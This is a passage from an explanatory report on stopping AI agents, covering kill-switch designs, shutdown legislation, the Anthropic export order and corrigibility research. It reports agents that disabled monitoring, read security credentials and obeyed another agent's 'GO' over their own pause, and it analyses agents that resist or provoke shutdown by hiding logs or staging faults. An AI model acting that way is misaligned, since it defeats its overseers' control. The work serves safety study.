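OpenAI has since built part of this into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on 9 November for its research computers. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to the model within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate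 this delay.

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a researcher or a monitoring system can order OpenAI's Control Room to stop a model, though the job's other programs may keep running. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, all model requests are blocked until it recovers. At the time of the announcement, this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

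Starting a research job in which a model acts as an agent is harder than stopping one, because the job must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. But if the approval remains valid after a stop, a researcher could register the same job again a minute later, and restarting would be almost as easy as stopping. It would be safer to suspend the approval until someone outside the researcher's team has reviewed the stop.

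OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its conclusion, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The advisory group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders and makes recommendations to OpenAI's management, so it is part of the company, though separate from the research team.

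### How many people should be able to stop an agent

Suppose 20 people can stop the retailer's database agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of stopping it wrongly in a given month. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop that month is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. Over a year, the chance rises to about 91 percent.

Giving more people the power to stop an agent also makes it less likely that a harmful session will go unstopped. If each person had a 30 percent chance of noticing a harmful session and stopping it in time, one person alone would miss 70 percent of them. Twenty people who notice problems independently would together miss fewer than one in a thousand.

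That benefit mostly disappears if everyone relies on the same alert. If the alert fails to appear for one harmful session in five, nobody will stop those sessions, however many people are allowed to. The last column assumes that each person has the same 30 percent chance of acting when the alert does appear.

| People who can stop the agent | At least one wrong stop in a month | Harmful session missed by all, if they notice independently | Harmful session missed by all, if they share one alert |
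|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost never | 20% |

With these numbers, five people with separate sources of information miss fewer harmful sessions and make fewer wrong stops than 20 or 100 people watching the same alert. Before adding more people from any one team, the retailer might choose a database engineer, a security analyst and a customer-service manager who hears complaints.

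Whether to go from five independent holders to 20 depends on the cost of a wrong stop. Suppose the agent has one harmful session a year, which would cause $200,000 of damage if nobody stopped it. The extra 15 people would prevent an average of about $2,800 of damage a month but add 0.15 wrong stops a month. If a wrong stop costs $2,000, the added stops cost only $300 a month, so the company should include the extra people. If a wrong stop halts a database move and costs $40,000, the added stops cost $6,000 a month, and five holders are enough. The company could still let the other 15 block deletions, because a mistaken block would do less harm.

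In practice, though, people do not act fully independently. The riders who passed the man on the Boston escalator could all have pressed the button, but each may have assumed that someone else would. Staff may also defer to a colleague who has already judged an alert harmless. A company can reduce both problems by making one person on each shift responsible for deciding whether to stop the agent, while still allowing everyone else to stop it.

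*Distributed Kill Switch*, an unsigned wiki page that draws on a talk at the consultancy Gartner, recommends that everyone who works with an agent should be able to stop its current task, but that fewer people should be able to stop a whole project. It advises companies to record and review each stop without punishing the person who ordered it. This is sensible because an employee punished for one wrong stop will be slower to order the next. But the evidence for the practice is thin. The page's example is Luyan Industries, a Chinese electronics manufacturer that reportedly lets any employee halt a project, and by the page's own account, nobody has independently corroborated the benefits.

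### Kill functions in trading firms

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to settle some of these questions. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use, which it calls "kill functionality". Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* gives 3 January 2018 as the date of the current rule.

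ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, allows the firm to use a combination of switches and procedures across several systems. But a single decision by the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once. The retailer could apply the same test by checking whether one decision at 2 a.m. would stop the copying program, the sub-agent and the six o'clock task, even if three people had to carry it out.

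The regulation also requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, either have direct access to the kill switch or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Firms must separate trading duties from risk control and compliance duties, and give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge traders. Someone else can therefore get a losing algorithm stopped when a trader wants to keep it running in the hope that it will recover.

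The rule on starting an algorithm is narrower, requiring a person chosen by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update. Restarting an unchanged algorithm after a stop is neither, so that requirement alone would not ensure an independent check on the restart.

Article 12 also requires a trading firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for every order it has sent. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its agents had sent requests that Hugging Face had been investigating for days. A company that kept similar records for its AI agents could answer an outside complaint much faster. Agents that use other people's credentials, as OpenAI's did, would still be harder to trace.

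Trading venues have a kill function too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself, when orders are erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the venue or a public authority. Cancellation at the member's request would be worth copying. If the retailer lost control of an agent that was sending thousands of payment requests, it could ask the payment company to refuse them. The two companies would need to agree beforehand on how to verify that the call came from the retailer.

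The comparison is only partial, because cancelling an unexecuted order is simpler than stopping an agent mid-task. The retailer's agent has already moved millions of records, while an unexecuted order has not yet changed who owns anything. Even in trading, ESMA recommends gradual procedures because withdrawing many orders suddenly can disrupt the market.

### Misuse of the right to stop

Someone who steals an administrator's account could use a kill switch to cause an outage, or to stop a fraud-checking agent just before placing fraudulent orders. In the July incident, agents came close to gaining this kind of power over OpenAI's defences, because the secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

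As a precaution, a company can create accounts that can stop an agent but cannot restart it, change its instructions or read its data. A thief with such an account could interrupt the retailer's copying but could not use the agent to steal records. These limits do not protect the fraud-checking agent, because stopping it is enough to help the thief. The retailer could require two people to approve stopping that agent, or automatically hold all suspicious orders while it is off.

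An attacker might also use a stolen account to lock out the people who would stop a harmful agent. At least one person should therefore be able to stop the agent without using the company's normal login system, for example through physical access to the network equipment.

A rival may be able to get an agent stopped with a false report, without stealing anything. Suppose the retailer sells through an online marketplace and uses an agent to update its prices. On the morning of a big sale, a competitor tells the marketplace that the agent is attacking its systems. If the marketplace blocks the retailer's account because of that report, the competitor gains a day's sales. The marketplace can check its own logs first, or slow the agent's requests while it calls the retailer. These precautions also help when someone misunderstands what the agent is doing and reports it in good faith.

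The marketplace could also let a pause expire after ten minutes unless its staff confirm the report, which limits the harm from a false report. But the agent would then restart without anyone's approval. This is acceptable for an agent that updates prices, but much less so for one that can delete customer records. For that agent, it would be safer to have a stop that holds until someone lifts it and a reviewer on duty.

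A forged restart order is usually more dangerous than a forged stop. During the July attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training may help, but a company should not rely on the model to judge whether a restart order is genuine. The program that runs the agent should accept the order only through a channel that no agent can write to.

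## Government powers to order a shutdown

A government may also order a developer to withdraw a model, even if the developer's staff disagree. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two models, because it had no law written for the purpose. Members of Congress have since proposed several such laws. The European Union already has one, though its procedures are slower.

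### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

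The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

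If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the newest models, which people understand least, would be exempt for months. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went on sale in September 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so OpenAI would have had no duties concerning it until January 2027 at the earliest. The sponsors probably meant revenue from a company's AI products in general. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the point, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

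A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The company would operate these controls itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, DHS would get no direct access to developers' servers. That article and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) both list throttling (slowing a model or giving it less computing power) among the required abilities, but the bill only tells DHS to consider requiring it, along with other mild measures such as disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. DHS could consider these measures and still require only the basic four.

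All four controls act on the model or on access to it, so none of them would stop the retailer's copying program or its six o'clock task.

The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

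- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

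Only the second kind requires any harm. If a covered product switched off security alerts without permission, as an OpenAI agent did on 3 October, that alone might justify an order. The far more serious Hugging Face breach might not, because the incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt and notes that OpenAI had not released the model involved. But the break-in arguably fell outside any test because it took place on Hugging Face's servers. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that an incident counts once its effects leave the test environment.

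Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no time limit and no procedure for lifting it. The order would therefore stay in force until DHS or a court lifted it. The company would have to notify users where practicable, confirm that it had carried out the order, and preserve the model's weights and activity records. With the weights preserved, the company could restore the same model if the order turned out to be wrong.

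A company that violated the act could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. DHS would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty.

### Appealing against an order under the bill

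Suppose DHS misreads a log and orders a shutdown at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company petitions at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the secretary has five days to decide. If the secretary hasn't answered by 9 a.m. the following Monday, the petition counts as refused under the bill. By then the model has been off for a week, and nobody outside the government has reviewed the order.

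A company that finds the error on Thursday has missed the deadline for a petition. It can still try to persuade DHS informally or, within 60 days, ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not require the company to petition DHS first or prevent the court from suspending the order during the review, so a company that is sure of its case would probably go to court on the first day.

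The petition is a weak safeguard because the official who issued the order also decides whether it was wrong. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to give the company reasons, although Congress must receive a report on the finding. Without knowing what the evidence is, the company would find it hard to rebut within 48 hours. The bill would be better if the secretary had to send the reasons with the order, and if the order expired after a week unless a court extended it.

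Customers would have even less protection under the bill. The retailer might receive notice that its model would become unavailable, but the bill would give it no right to petition and no compensation. It could seek a remedy under its contract with the developer, but the contract may well excuse an outage that a government ordered.

### The Senate's emergency button and the FRONTIER Act

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the bill quickly, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

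Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. The thresholds for computing cost and revenue in H.R. 9917 largely avoid Paul's objection.

Kennedy's version doesn't provide for government shutdown orders, so it also avoids mistaken ones. But a company can have a working switch and decide not to use it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A government order could overrule such a decision if officials knew about the danger. If the company stopped a model by mistake, its customers would again depend on their contracts.

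Both bills were still pending at the start of December. By 5 October, H.R. 9917 had cosponsors from both parties, most of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will by then be part of the House Democratic leadership, which sets the new majority's agenda. Paul's objection blocked only Kennedy's attempt to bypass the ordinary process, so the Senate could still consider Kennedy's bill that way.

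A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act before an incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop a dangerous training run, which H.R. 9917 might not cover. But the secretary would have to judge harm that had not yet happened, so mistaken orders would be harder to recognise, even afterwards.

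### The order against Anthropic in June

Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

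The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Both were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. A company can stop one group without stopping others only if it can tell them apart, as with the retailer's agents that share one login. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

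The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but that an order covering every foreign national, even inside the United States, was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

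The legal basis was doubtful. Users of a hosted model send it text and get text back, but never receive its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. The department would probably answer that outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on its replies. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, without explaining how the models served those users.

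Whether the order was also a mistake on the facts is still disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the method exposing a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both sides had reason to defend themselves, and the letter contained no evidence to help outsiders decide between them.

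On 26 June, the department eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Access began to return on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

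As far as the record shows, negotiation ended the order before any court ruled on it. The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Negotiation favours developers whose executives can get a meeting with the commerce secretary. It also lets the government obtain promises in exchange for withdrawing an order that may have been wrong.

Customers had no time to prepare. Suppose the retailer's database agent and sub-agent had been running on Fable 5 that Friday and lost access to it at midnight. In the four hours since 8 p.m., they would have copied and checked 1.6 million records. The copying program doesn't need a model, so it would have copied the other 2.4 million by 6 a.m. The scheduled task would then have switched the website to the new copies, even though those 2.4 million records had not been checked. Anthropic's other models were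 still available, but someone would have had to be awake to move the agent to one of them.

### European law and earlier promises

The EU's AI Act treats the stop button separately from the power to order a stop. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let the person overseeing the system stop it with a button or similar procedure. The system must stop "in a safe state", which suits software that an abrupt stop could damage. The requirement was to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The retailer's database agent would probably not count as high-risk.

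National authorities can require a company to withdraw a dangerous high-risk system. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

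The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of ordering a withdrawal, and the provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. These rules protect a developer from a mistaken order much better than H.R. 9917 would. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than two weeks, so stopping a similar attack would depend on the urgent procedure working well.

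Before these laws, governments relied mostly on companies' promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This was a promise to impose a deployment block, though news reports called it a kill switch. The commitments left each decision to the company itself and gave governments no power to enforce the promise.

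In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down the training of such a model and every copy under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer, but no agency could have ordered a shutdown by itself, so the developer could have argued its case before a judge first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

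SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains no such duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on disclosure. Montana's Right to Compute Act requires a risk management policy, which replaced the original bill's requirement that operators be able to take critical infrastructure out of an AI system's control.

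The options after a mistaken order vary widely:

| Law, bill or order | Who can order a stop | What the developer can do | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | The secretary of homeland security | Petition within 48 hours, or go to court within 60 days | Receive notice where practicable |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | Restart the model | Rely on its contract |
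| June export-control letter | The commerce secretary | Negotiate, seek a licence or sue | Sue, with uncertain prospects |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Respond beforehand in most cases, offer commitments or go to court | Rely mainly on its contract |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, if the attorney general sued | Defend itself before the judge | Rely mainly on its contract |

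### Chips that need a renewable licence

All these powers depend on a company obeying an order. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that governments could instead enforce some rules through the hardware. One of its ideas is an operating licence for the specialised chips that train and run large models:

1. The manufacturer builds a secure module into each chip, with a key for checking whether a licence is genuine.
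2. An authority issues a digitally signed licence that works only on that chip and only for a limited time or amount of computing.
3. The module checks the signature and tracks how much of the licence remains.
4. Before the licence runs out, the owner asks for another, and the authority checks whether the owner has followed the rules.
5. If the authority refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the old licence expires.

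This is a dead man's switch, so it could work even if the owner ignores orders. It could also stop copies of a model whose developer has lost control of the weights, as long as the copies run on licensed chips.

As with access tokens, a shorter licence allows a faster stop but makes owners depend more on the issuer. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for almost a month after the authority decided not to renew it. Hourly licences would reduce the wait to an hour at most, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would then need 2.4 million renewals a day. Losing a licence also stops everything running on the chip, including a hospital's software if it shares the chip with a dangerous agent.

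An owner who wrongly lost a licence would need a quick appeal and a short emergency licence to cover the wait. The owner's customers would need that emergency licence even more, since they may not know which chips they are using.

The licensing scheme remains a proposal, and it would not cover chips already in use without a suitable module. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require only that exported chips be able to verify their location, without needing a licence to keep running. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025 because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This objection is serious because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to banned users, and anyone who disabled the authority could stop chips everywhere.

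### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the AI Kill Switch Act immediately against cyber intrusions. The July attack is evidence for his view, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before anyone connected them to OpenAI, so DHS would not have known which company to order to act. The duty to maintain shutdown controls is probably more useful than the emergency order. OpenAI took ten days to shut down every known version of the models involved, and it might have been faster if it had been required to prove it could do this. The order would still be useful if a company knew of a danger and refused to act.

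Thierer also fears that a legal minimum would become a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. This is a good reason to test the controls regularly instead of accepting a document that describes them, but a weaker reason to have no minimum.

Shutdown orders are harder to apply to models whose weights have been published. The R Street Institute points out that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a downloaded file has none. H.R. 9917 does not specify whether a developer that publishes its weights must be able to shut down other people's copies. Requiring this would in practice stop covered companies from publishing their largest models. Without the requirement, those copies would keep running after an order, and many of the companies hosting them would earn too little to be covered. SB 1047 limited the duty to copies the developer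 controlled. H.R. 9917 leaves the choice to DHS, which must consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, but Congress ought to make such a large decision itself.

A shutdown can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that it could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. Moving them to an earlier version would help, but an agent halfway through a task may not be able to hand over its work. DHS could require developers to rehearse the move once a year with willing customers, so that the first attempt does not happen during an emergency.

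The hardest objection to answer is that officials could misuse these powers for political ends. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Nobody has proved this, but the suspicion is difficult to dispel because the order came in a private letter that gave no reasons. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request, so officials can evidently influence a release without a formal order.

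Supporters of a statute can reply that this is why one is needed. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". H.R. 9917 would require a specific finding, consultation with other officials and a report to Congress, and would let the company go to court. But it would not change the export-control power. An administration that wanted to avoid those requirements could send another private letter, unless Congress also limited the use of export rules against hosted models.

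## Why an agent would accept being stopped

An order to stop, whether from a government or an on-call engineer, usually reaches an agent in the middle of a task, and obeying it leaves the task unfinished. At 2 a.m. the retailer's agent still has 1.6 million records to move. If it chose its actions only by how many records they would move, it would favour any action that kept it running, even if it had no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper discussed later in this section, illustrates this with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

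Controls on credentials and gateways can halt an agent whatever its goal, but an agent with enough access may tamper with them, as OpenAI's agents did when they switched off monitoring in October. Researchers have therefore asked how to build an agent that has no reason to resist being stopped. Most of their answers are mathematical models of a program that always picks the action with the highest expected score. A language model may not choose this way, so these results show which incentives could arise but not how any particular product behaves.

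### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They set at least four conditions:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
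- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other agents.

Under the last condition, the retailer's agent could launch only sub-agents that also accept correction.

Soares and colleagues prove that when an agent is rewarded for shutting down on command, a reward of the wrong size gives it a reason to prevent or provoke the command. Suppose that finishing the transfer scores 100 points and that there is a 30 percent chance of someone pressing the stop button first. The agent could cut that chance to 10 percent by hiding a log entry, or raise it to 90 percent by staging an alarming fault. Either trick takes 5 points off its score for finishing. The table gives the agent's expected score.

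| Reward for shutting down when told | Leave the button alone | Hide the log entry | Stage a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 300 | 160 | 115.5 | 279.5 |

With a reward of 20, the agent does best by hiding the evidence. With a reward of 300, it does best by frightening someone into pressing the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to do so. It leaves the button alone only when the two outcomes are worth the same. But then it doesn't care whether the button works, so it has no reason to repair a broken one and fails the third condition.

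They think adding penalties for deception doesn't solve this either, because the agent would still gain by finding a trick that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later reduced the shutdown problem to three conditions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third condition makes the problem hard, since a program that does nothing would satisfy the other two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the problem in almost the same way.

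Thornley also proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that expects a better result if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the button from working on it, and one that expects a better result from shutting down will press the button. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button and considers only the results.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out what changes when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its task but prefer to stop once asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a prediction about every agent. But Thorstad is asking whether agents would resist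 shutdown when the alternative is the end of humanity, and a company needs its agents to stop when much less is at stake. An agent that would never cause a catastrophe might still ignore a request to stop if it considers the request a minor mistake.

He also argues that one remedy sacrifices too much. Researchers have trained simple agents to be neutral between long and short runs, so that they gain nothing by extending their runs. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral one is as likely to leave it alone as to press it, however many coins it would miss. A neutral database agent would have no preference about whether to ask an engineer to postpone a planned 3 a.m. restart, even if one more hour would let it finish its task.

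### Learning under interruption

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a worker shuts it down and takes it back indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average of 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes brought in. A robot that could reach its own stop button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

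"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. In the long run, the agent behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it does not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning methods, both estimate how much reward each action leads to. After every step, Q-learning updates its estimate as if the best known action will come next, even if an operator is about to force a different one. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so forced actions lower its estimate of whatever led to them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible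 too: updating with an action the agent would have chosen itself. A further proof covers an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a world with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in each situation infinitely often. If the operator always interrupted the robot at the warehouse door, the robot would never learn what lies beyond it. The stop must therefore sometimes fail while the agent is learning, although its reliability can rise towards 100 percent. That is acceptable in a simulator, but few people would accept an emergency stop that sometimes failed on a machine that could hurt someone.

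The result also doesn't carry over directly to today's AI agents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all learning methods, including policy search, can be made safely interruptible. Policy search adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and most reinforcement learning on language models works this way.

Ignoring future interruptions has a drawback too. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that somebody interrupts every night at 2 a.m., and say it should prepare to minimize the damage. The retailer would want the same. An agent that knew about a 2 a.m. stop could finish its batch at 1:55 and cancel the six o'clock task, but one that acts as though no stop is coming would do neither. Orseau and Armstrong think that preparing for interruptions may need a completely different solution.

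### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent could have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

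Suppose the retailer's agent has finished copying and is considering whether to delete the old records. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the deletion is worth +10 to the retailer and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20, because another department still uses the old server. The average values are:

Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring to a person who always judges rightly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

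Deferring is worth 6 more than acting because the person prevents the bad deletion and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

People make mistakes, though. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether by blocking a good deletion or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

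0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.3 × (−20) × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. An agent this unsure should defer even to someone who is wrong four times in ten. But the limit on *e* falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

| Agent's probability that the deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
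|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

Unreliable stops therefore weaken an agent's reason to defer, as well as costing the company money. In the earlier example of a monitor watching a million sessions, only about 9 percent of the stops were right. An agent that knew this and had the payoffs above would expect to gain about 7 points by ignoring a stop (0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 ≈ 7.3). Obeying would be better only if the possible harm were more than about ten times the possible gain. The same rule determines when a company should act on an alarm, so an agent that shared the company's estimates would accept the stops that the company was right to order, but an agent with different estimates might not.

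Using one error rate for everything is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, which gives the agent more reason to defer. They also accept that some people should not hold the switch, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything, because it would then ask about every batch of records, and the engineer might as well move them by hand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same dilemma, in which an agent that is too certain has less reason to let a fallible person switch it off, and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

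### When the agent's reasoning is wrong

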